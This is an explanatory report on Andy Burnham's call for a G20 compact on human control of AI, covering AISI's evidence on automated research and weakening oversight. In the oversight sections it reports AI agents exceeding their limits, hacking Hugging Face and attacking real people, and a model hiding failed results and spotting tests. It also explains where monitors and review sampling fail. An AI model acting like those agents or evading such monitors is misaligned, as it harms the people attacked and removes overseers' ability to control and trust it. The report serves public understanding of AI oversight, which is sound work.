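# Andy Burnham's call for an international agreement on human control of AI

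## What did Burnham call for, and how did he come to it?

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, called on the world's governments to agree that humans must always keep control of artificial intelligence. He wants the G20, a forum of the largest economies, to adopt an agreement on AI safety at a summit Britain will host in Manchester in November 2027. The proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, has four aims, which Burnham calls guardrails. Governments have yet to negotiate it.

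Burnham made the call at his first appearance before the House of Commons Liaison Committee. Its members chair the select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs who scrutinise the work of government, and they question the Prime Minister about policy, usually three times a year, according to Beyond the Vote's *Liaison Committee (Commons)*. In his first answer, which was about a cyberattack, Burnham told the chair, Meg Hillier, that he had "something significant to say about AI" and wondered whether this was the moment for it, according to the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). She preferred to come to it later. Liam Byrne, chair of the business, innovation, science and trade committee, later asked how Britain would defend itself against AI-enabled attacks and against AI systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe. Burnham gave his statement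 in reply, and Byrne posted a transcript of it the same day in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the best known. A model that counts as frontier this year may no longer qualify next year, as newer models overtake it.

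Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The fear is that if each generation is better than the last at building the next, progress could speed up while the people who might check it drop out of the work. Companies already use AI to build their models, with people still directing the effort, so the change Burnham is worried about would start as an increase in AI's existing role before becoming a change in kind. He told MPs that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed those words to his scientific advisers, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment on a passage he had just read aloud, in which the advisers called the whole matter highly uncertain.

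Those advisers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. Rishi Sunak set it up in 2023 as Prime Minister, and Burnham credited him for it at the hearing. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, liken its work to crash-testing a car before it goes on sale, and report that it was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models. AISI has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which the Associated Press put at about $10 million a year in ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

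The G20 brings together the leaders of the largest economies. Its presidency passes to a different member each year, and Britain holds it in 2027, after the United States. Members decide by consensus and their declarations are not legally binding, so a compact of this kind would be a political promise between governments.

### The principle and the four guardrails

The formal wording of the core principle is in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a release that No 10 put out on the afternoon of the hearing: "humans must always retain control over AI systems." To the committee Burnham put it a little more loosely, as humans having to "remain in control of this technology". Under the principle come the four guardrails, which in substance are these:

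1. AI does what people want of it, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public learn of the risks.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm", with developers building it for science and medicine and keeping it away from bad actors.

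Burnham's spoken version went further than the written one in at least one place. He told MPs that the independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", which No 10 left out of its summary. This detail matters because an expert inside a company who watches a model in training can learn things that an outsider who receives the finished product cannot. He also asked for control "at every level", which could cover anything from a model's design to how a customer uses it.

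The last item on the list combines two aims. Reuters reported it as maximising benefits, while Self (2026), in *Burnham*, listed it as misuse, and what Burnham told the committee supports both readings. He wanted the greatest benefit for humanity, and he also wanted developers to concentrate their models "in the hands of good actors". Taken at face value, the second aim is hard to reconcile with publishing a model for anyone to download, though Burnham did not make that connection in the published exchange.

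The four are aims, not yet rules. In the release, No 10 did not specify how much control is enough or who would choose the independent experts, and it set no penalty for developers who turn them away. Burnham was fairly open about this. He described the list as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", and said he had borrowed the word "guardrails" from President Trump. He also said Britain had no monopoly on wisdom and described its role as that of a convener.

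Alongside the principle, Burnham announced that he will chair a new AI Cabinet Committee, a standing group of ministers charged with pursuing AI's opportunities as well as managing its dangers. He is offering AISI's expertise to other countries that want help making frontier models safe, and offering companies its help with independent evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain receives the presidency. According to Reuters, Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit before acting. He did not set an earlier date for an agreement.

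Most of this was still only planned in the first days of December. So far there had been a hearing, some published documents and some phone calls. The documents included the four-page letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026) had briefed Burnham on 29 November, and his *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), a two-page follow-up that No 10 published on the evening of the hearing. On 28 November he had spoken to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. According to No 10, he pressed both men on what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress concerned them and what governments should do. No 10 also said that he would speak to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in the coming days. Neither side appears to have announced since then that they spoke.

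### From "not a priority" to a tipping point

Little in Burnham's record that summer suggested he would make such a call. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, asked sources about the incoming team's plans and concluded that AI was not a priority, though the team meant to fit it into their existing agenda of moving power and money out of London and reforming public services. Manthorpe's sources said the team thought the government was already getting a lot right on AI and hoped to use the technology to rebuild public services. The team also wanted to depend less on the United States, but had not yet defined how. Frontier safety was not among the main elements. Naughton (2026), in *The six principles of AI*, wondered on 3 July whether Burnham had done much thinking about AI at all, and remarked that if so "he's been keeping it to himself".

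Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July. *Andy Burnham accuses UK of taking wrong turns since the 1980s* (Lawless, 2026) reported that his first speech in office was about where the country had gone wrong over four decades. Cavanaugh and Singer, writing that week, saw an AI agenda made up largely of domestic problems: data centres facing waits of up to fifteen years for a grid connection, industrial power at three times American prices, and four-fifths of working data-centre capacity in London. They also warned that foreign policy would intrude, because a handful of American and Chinese companies control the technology and Britain could not be sure of access to it.

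Manthorpe had asked whether the "not a priority" policy would survive an "AI shock". Several arrived in quick succession. In July, during a test, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) got past the limits that the company had set for them, coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised the episode with Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, in a letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked him whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after such an incident. (Onwurah was among the MPs facing Burnham on 30 November.)

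The subject came up five days after her letter at Prime Minister's Questions, the weekly session in which MPs question the Prime Minister. *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association report published by AJ Bell, covers the exchange and the events around it. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had written that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. The Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about that report. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and immediately added that it might also help keep people safer. He cited Narayan's new seat at the Cabinet table as a sign that he took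 the subject seriously. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wanted much more. He wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) to ask for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Burnham changed his position in September, before the hearing that made the change famous. On the eve of the UN General Assembly, he told reporters that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a worldwide deal on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, drawing on a Politico report, writes that he argued Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China, together with AISI's expertise, could make it an "honest broker". He said warnings from people who knew the technology had made him think again. He also said he did not want to become a "doom-monger" and was looking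 for a middle ground between AI's benefits and dangers.

Burnham was speaking with Donald Trump in mind, whom he was about to meet for the first time as Prime Minister. Trump had acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings of existential danger a "HOAX", and Burnham intended to assure him that Britain would take a measured approach. Burnham was then due to address the General Assembly on the evening of 22 September, where he planned to ask countries to work together on AI for good and promise that Britain would take the lead. He later told the Liaison Committee that he had committed Britain in September to putting AI at the very top of its G20 agenda.

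At home, the government was still undecided. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Burnham's November statement differed from what he had said in September more in its alarm than in its policy. He had already proposed a G20 deal with Britain as convener. In November he added a principle to base the deal on, the four aims, and a much darker account of why it was urgent. In September he had been looking for a middle ground, but now he told MPs that the world was at "the tipping point where it could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", and the prepared text that No 10 released called the tipping point "dangerous". He still insisted that he did not mean to alarm anybody, and he spoke at some length about health research and productivity.

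He gave the committee several reasons for the change: AISI's letter, his talks with other leaders, and his direct conversations with the leading labs, where he had found people who wanted governments to step in. He also mentioned that the King had been convening work on the subject. The letter got most of the attention afterwards, but it can hardly have been the only cause. It reached him on the Sunday, and on the Monday he had a Cabinet committee and four principles ready to announce. He told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking and had been picking up comment "from various quarters" while preparing for the G20. More likely, the letter gave him a public document to support a case that he and his officials had been assembling for some weeks. Reuters reported his remark that it was "unbelievable" how fast the issue had grown in importance since July, and judging by his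 first weeks in office, he probably meant it.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) in the last week of November also weighed on the hearing. The DWP pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other British department. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, dates the attack to Thursday 26 November; Hillier, opening the hearing, placed it on the Friday. Officials took online services down as a precaution, following a plan they had rehearsed. Payments continued, but on 1 December the online services were still down and the government had not said when they would return.

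In a single reply, Burnham expressed two different levels of certainty that AI was involved in the attack. He first said that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" an attack that used AI tools, but a few sentences later he said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". In its release, No 10 said only that the evidence "suggested" this. Pat McFadden, the Work and Pensions Secretary, told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI tools. It seems that officials had inferred the use of AI from how the attack unfolded, and that the Prime Minister once stated this inference as a fact.

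Much else was still unknown when Martin wrote. The government had not named a suspect or identified the agency that made the assessment about AI. It also had not said whether AI had helped human hackers or an AI agent had carried out the intrusion itself, a difference that matters greatly to anyone worried about control. Burnham and the department both said they had no evidence so far that personal data had been lost, but some of the affected systems held such data, and Martin treats the question as open.

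Burnham presented the attack as part of a trend. He said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals. The number of reports depends on victims coming forward and on somebody judging that AI played a part, and both may have become more common, along with the attacks themselves, in a month when AI was widely discussed. The NCSC had separately described "a marked rise" in such attacks, but stressed that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that organisations needed to get the basics right.

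The government's response was mostly about cyber defence. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, asked the DWP for an expert-led review of the lessons, and asked the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, to commission a rapid review of every department's defences. Ministers also plan to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The amendment would commit them to reviewing whether the bill should cover government services too. A National Cyber Action Plan, which the government has delayed more than once, is due on 9 December.

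From what has been made public, the attack was a case of misuse, in which somebody used AI tools against a government department. That is a reason to keep capable models away from criminals and hostile states, and to patch the department's systems. It is little evidence that developers could lose control of AI that builds its own successors, and Burnham relied on AISI's letter for that claim. Some of the coverage conflated the attack with this larger warning. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, introduced the "tipping point" as a warning in the wake of the attack. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, did much the same, and also reported Narayan's advice of 2 December that people should open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience".

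## What evidence did the AI Security Institute give him?

Burnham's warning about AI that builds its own successors is based on a four-page letter from AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They write that AI companies are handing more of their research to AI, which could speed that research up, while people are finding it harder to check what the AI systems are doing. If both trends continue, they argue, AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it.

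Most of the evidence in the letter comes from outside AISI. AISI itself examined how OpenAI's current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, behaves when it is being tested, and it tracks how fast models are improving at hacking. The figures on AI's share of research come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which counted their own agents' work. METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated how much faster research now moves.

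### What the directors concluded

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that, if nothing changes, AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They thought the resulting harm might be significant. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the sentence in full. According to The Straits Times, Burnham read it aloud to MPs, including the words about uncertainty.

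The directors said only that this "could" happen, and they qualified even that as "highly uncertain". They gave no date or probability. Burnham's phrase "tipping point" is stronger, and it does not appear in any of the passages that Reuters or Faisal quoted from the letter. He was entitled to draw his own conclusion, but it went further than what his advisers had told him.

Some of the press went a little further than AISI. The Associated Press report on ABC News opened by describing AI as "in danger of speeding beyond human control", and said further down that AISI believes this, "though is not certain". That is a much weaker warning than "highly uncertain", because almost any forecaster would admit to not being certain. The headline on Woollacott's article was about AI operating without human control "soon", a word the directors did not use in their judgement. Readers who saw only the headlines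 would have got a rough date that AISI had not given.

### How much of the research AI now does

ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, reports that the average OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work for each working day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. This is the most dramatic-sounding OpenAI figure and the easiest to misread. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* gave the company's count for mid-August as 3.1, which fits the trend. The figure of almost six probably comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a post of 18 November with a section on how much its staff use agents.

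OpenAI is counting the time its agents run. An eight-hour run adds one day to the total whether or not the agent finds anything useful, and a researcher can run several agents at once. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) objected that the August figure does not count discoveries, successful experiments or better models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published on 6 September, had made a similar point, warning that AI research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind the company's usage figures.

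Faisal also reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' September usage at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. This is better evidence that the company finds the agents useful, because computing power is expensive and OpenAI has other uses for it. However, the figure still measures inputs. The ratio would be smaller with equity included, and it depends on the price OpenAI puts on its own computing.

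Success rates are more informative, and they are uneven. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Agents with this record are useful to a research team but some way from replacing it.

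OpenAI has also rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its models to get that rating, according to ai-monitor. OpenAI graded its own model on its own scale, so outsiders cannot use the rating to measure how much Astra contributes to self-improvement. The rating is still worth taking seriously as an admission, because a developer has little obvious reason to exaggerate this kind of danger.

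Anthropic's figure rose even more steeply, from under 1% of the company's research and development led by AI in February to 26% in August. Both Faisal and ai-monitor give these numbers, and Faisal adds that nobody has independently audited them. ai-monitor explains "led" as AI taking the lead while people supervise, but neither summary describes how Anthropic divided its research into pieces or decided who had led each one. This matters because AI could have led a quarter of the tasks, many of them small, without making a quarter of the decisions that shape a model.

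An earlier episode is a reason for some caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low, but only because of other evidence.

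### METR's estimate

The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from METR's later work. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear test of success.

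Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought this difference might arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

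METR's best guess is twice as fast, but the range starts at 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so apparently not to all of them.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that guess substantially uncertain. If the old pace counts as 1 and the contributions add up, AI would have raised it to about 1.8, and other changes would account for the remaining 0.2. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

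Retellings tend to omit these qualifications. ai-monitor reports that the models are improving twice as fast because of AI, which attributes the whole speedup to AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carried the Associated Press story, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, and its opening summary left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters for Burnham's argument because choosing which research to do is not a well-specified task.

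Outsiders cannot check the most important part of METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR added that some of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe.

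Liam Byrne's committee asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the omitted information, which he said was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

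Anthropic's agreement is worth something, since its managers have seen the missing evidence. But the company's public statements have been more reassuring than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the same report and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

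AISI's own measure of how fast AI is improving is based on hacking. Woollacott reports that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. Most researchers measure the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. By February, with newer models, the doubling time was under five months, which is more than fivefold growth in a year, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. This trend bears directly on attacks like the one on the DWP. It is also indirect evidence about whether AI can do AI research, since progress in one kind of technical work often comes with progress in others.

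### Whether people can still check the work

The directors also argued that oversight is failing to keep up. In a passage that Faisal quotes, they told Burnham that nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers want. Reuters quoted them as writing that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This doesn't mean the techniques will fail, but the lack of evidence is worrying enough for a technology this powerful.

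Their clearest example is the volume of activity on Anthropic's internal platform, where ai-monitor reports that about 30,000 agents work at once. An automated monitor flagged around 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic presumably counted these, since it runs the platform. ai-monitor does not give the period covered or explain how the company chose which transcripts to read.

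How the 50 transcripts were chosen affects how alarming the ratio is. If a second automated system picked the worst 50 flagged transcripts, and did so accurately, people might have seen most of what mattered. A random sample would support only a weak conclusion. Even if all 50 were harmless, the reviewers could be 95% confident only that no more than about 6% of the flagged transcripts were serious, which could still mean some 6,000 serious cases. Either way, Anthropic is relying on AI to supervise AI, and people see very little of the result.

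AISI examined how well that works with Astra. Here the institute did the measuring, and Faisal and ai-monitor report the same percentages. Its testers gave Astra records of another model's behaviour that contained known violations of safety rules and asked it to find them. Astra missed 19%. When the testers also showed it the other model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, Astra missed 51%. (Faisal describes these as percentages of transcripts and ai-monitor as percentages of violations, which comes to the same thing if each transcript contained one violation.)

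Oddly, more information made Astra a worse reviewer, possibly because the written reasoning contained plausible excuses that it accepted. This is awkward for developers, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways they hope to catch bad intentions. Astra still caught about half of the violations in the harder condition. That is too few for it to be the only supervisor, though another model, or Astra with different instructions, might do better.

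Astra also suspected a test in 85% of AISI's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. This undermines evaluation in general, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real work, in which case a good result reveals little about how it usually behaves. How much it undermines evaluation depends on how often Astra suspects a test when it is doing real work, which neither summary reports. If that were also 85%, its suspicion would not help it tell tests from real work. AISI also found Astra hiding failed results from reviewers, according to Faisal, who does not say how often.

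The letter also mentioned the July incident involving OpenAI's agents, which the company noticed only after Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor.

All this shows that today's oversight has serious gaps, but it is weaker evidence that oversight is getting worse. Showing that oversight "weakens" would require earlier values to compare with the 85%, the 19% and the one in 2,000, and neither summary reports any. ai-monitor does report that newer models solve more of their complex tasks without writing out visible steps, which leaves reviewers with less to read. The growth in agent activity also suggests that oversight is weakening, since the number of people available to read transcripts is very unlikely to have grown twelvefold this year, as OpenAI's agent-days have.

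### Does it follow that a tipping point is near?

If all of the letter's figures are right, AI does much more of the research than it did in January, and research at one leading company goes about twice as fast. Neither fact on its own means that AI is about to take over its own development. If AI doubled the speed of research once and gave no further speed-up, ten years of progress would take five, but progress would not keep accelerating. A runaway requires a feedback loop in which each improvement speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even though improvements usually become harder to find. METR's estimate compares the past year with the period before it. Researchers would need to see the speed-up keep growing over several periods to identify such a loop.

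It is also hard to tell where routine AI development ends and recursive self-improvement begins, a question Jackson takes up in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*. Programmers have used software to write better software for decades. Burnham's definition depends on whether people have dropped out of the work, and so far they have not. OpenAI wrote in September that its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. However, Anthropic researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested to them such contributions could come soon.

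Sceptics point to the parts of research that AI has not sped up, which limit how much faster the whole can go. Let *c* be the share of a researcher's time spent coding, and suppose AI makes coding *s* times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Research as a whole then goes 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*) times as fast. If coding takes half the time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would go only twice as fast. Kwa, a researcher at METR, used this kind of reasoning to estimate how much Anthropic's researchers gain from AI, and noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

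The calculation assumes that researchers work as they did before, but they probably do not. When code takes little effort to produce, a team can try out many ideas that it would once have talked over and dropped. One example in the discussion around Kwa's post is of people who find good ideas about as often as before but can test more of them with less effort. Such a team gains something, but less than its output of code would suggest. This is one reason to distrust counts of code or agent-days as measures of progress.

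Judgement is the bottleneck that matters most to the argument about control, because people would give it up last. It is also the hardest to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had clearly accelerated on several measures, seemingly from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. Programming and mathematics benchmarks have right answers, but a company often can't tell clearly which experiment is worth a month of its computing power until the month is over.

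Computing power and experiments set a more physical limit. A large training run takes weeks whether a person or an agent designed it, and thousands of agents with good ideas would have to queue for the same chips. Running the agents also takes chips, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up agent bills of $23,000 a day. METR's results weaken this objection a little, since Anthropic's progress accelerated without faster growth in training compute. But training compute may still have been growing, and better algorithms may be easier to find at first than later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how well supported that conclusion was.

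Anthropic's models now solve most of the tasks in many of the company's benchmarks, so the scores have little room left to rise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a feedback loop did begin, benchmark scores might not show it clearly.

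Informed people disagree about dates. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, described a trend that would let AI agents match human researchers on hard, months-long projects within a decade. It also cited economic models in which automated research produces many years of progress in months. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher sooner, by March 2028. In September it announced that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company intends the automated researcher to work under human supervision, so achieving it would not amount to full recursive self-improvement.

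The letter's figures do not show when, or whether, AI will reach that point, but Burnham's case does not depend on an early date. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially, and add to the danger, well before AI automated all of it. If that happened, oversight could fall behind without a tipping point, while people were still nominally in charge.

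## What would it take for humans always to retain control?

Burnham's first guardrail requires three things: AI does what people want, people can tell when it is going wrong, and they can step in. This is more demanding than formal authority. A manager who signs off work that nobody has checked has authority over it but little control. Burnham's phrase "control at every level" implies a fourth requirement, that people decide whether and how companies build the next generation of models. If recursive self-improvement is the danger, this requirement matters most, because a company might be able to switch off any system it runs and still have let AI decide what the next one will be.

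In late 2026 the leading companies are fairly good at stopping their own systems but much worse at noticing when something is wrong. Nobody can guarantee that a model will do what its developers want. People still decide what gets built next, partly because AI cannot yet manage without them.

### Doing what people want

Researchers call this part alignment. Developers first have to decide what they want the model to do, including whose instructions it should follow and how it should handle conflicting ones. Then they have to train it to pursue that goal rather than a different one that produces the same behaviour in training. The last and hardest step is finding good reason to believe that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody tested.

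The directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) told Burnham that nobody yet knows how to keep AI under human control reliably, which they had learned partly from experience. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a hacking exercise that its staff ran 122 times with several models, giving the agents access to the open internet and turning off some safety filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

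The institute later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

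If no known method makes a model act as intended, a principle that humans must *always* retain control may seem impossible to meet. The Prime Minister's Office invited this objection by describing the tipping point as the moment when AI improves itself in ways that "we can't fully understand or guarantee we could control". If that guarantee is taken literally, nobody can give it for today's models.

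The reply is that humans can keep control of an AI that sometimes disobeys. Engineers run chemical plants safely with valves that sometimes fail, because they plan for the failure. In the same way, a developer can run an unreliable model in a sealed environment, limit what it can reach, watch it and shut it off. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company contains models in such environments during research and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

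This reply is good for current models but weaker for their successors. Unlike a valve, a capable model might look for a way round the safety system, and it might behave well only while people are watching. As models become more capable, their safety will depend more on alignment, which is the part researchers understand least.

### Noticing when it goes wrong

To notice a problem, an organisation needs a record of what its systems did, a way to pick out the suspicious parts, and a person with the time to read them and the standing to raise an alarm. AISI's incident shows how easily one of these can be missing. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July. Although AISI's job is to study this kind of behaviour, its security team took up to three days to notice, spotting unusual data transfers on 28 July. The team then contained the problem within about an hour. Dunton reports in *AI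 Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI planned to introduce active monitoring of its tests, which it thought would have revealed the activity sooner.

Then there is the amount of material. Anthropic's staff read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that its monitor had flagged, and a short calculation shows how much a check of that size can catch. Suppose that a share *p* of the flagged transcripts is serious and that people read *n* of them at random. Their chance of seeing at least one serious case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Anthropic has not published *p*, so the values used here are assumptions:

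- If 1% of the flagged transcripts are serious, or 1,000 in all, the chance is 1 − 0.99^50, about 39%.
- If 10 of the 100,000 are serious, the chance is about 0.5%.

Reviewers would have to read about 300 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one serious one if 1% were serious, and about 26,000 if only 10 transcripts were. Hiring more readers would help catch common problems, but they would still miss rare ones, which can be the most important.

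Better selection improves the chance of seeing a serious case far more than extra reading does. Suppose a second monitor ranks the flagged transcripts and puts all 10 serious ones on a shortlist of 500. People who read 50 of those 500 at random would have about a 65% chance of seeing a serious case, up from 0.5% for the same amount of reading. If the second monitor missed half of the serious cases, roughly as Astra did in the harder version of AISI's test, the chance would still be about 41%. But if the monitor can't detect some kind of bad behaviour, people who read only the shortlist will never see it. This is a reason to read some transcripts at random as well, including some that no monitor flagged.

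Seeing one case can be enough to find the others if they are connected. Most of the 19 actions in AISI's incident came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so a reviewer who found any part of it would probably have found the rest. The calculation assumes that a reviewer who sees a serious case will recognise it.

### Stepping in

Of the four parts, this one is in the best condition. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running on the company's research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitoring model inspects the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends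 the job's identity number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers that would produce it check whether the job still has permission, and refuse. The delay can be up to 35 seconds because those computers briefly store recent permissions. OpenAI wants to eliminate it.

The best feature of the design is that if Control Room fails, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, every job that depends on it loses permission to run until the service returns. An agent that attacked the off switch would therefore stop itself, if the design works as OpenAI intends.

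The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring model decides to intervene. In July, a switch like this would have saved AISI most of an hour out of three days. Stopping a model's output also does not undo what it has already done, such as sending an email or copying a file. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a separate system with its own shutdown procedures.

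People also have to be willing to use the switch when doing so is against their own interests. OpenAI showed some willingness when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

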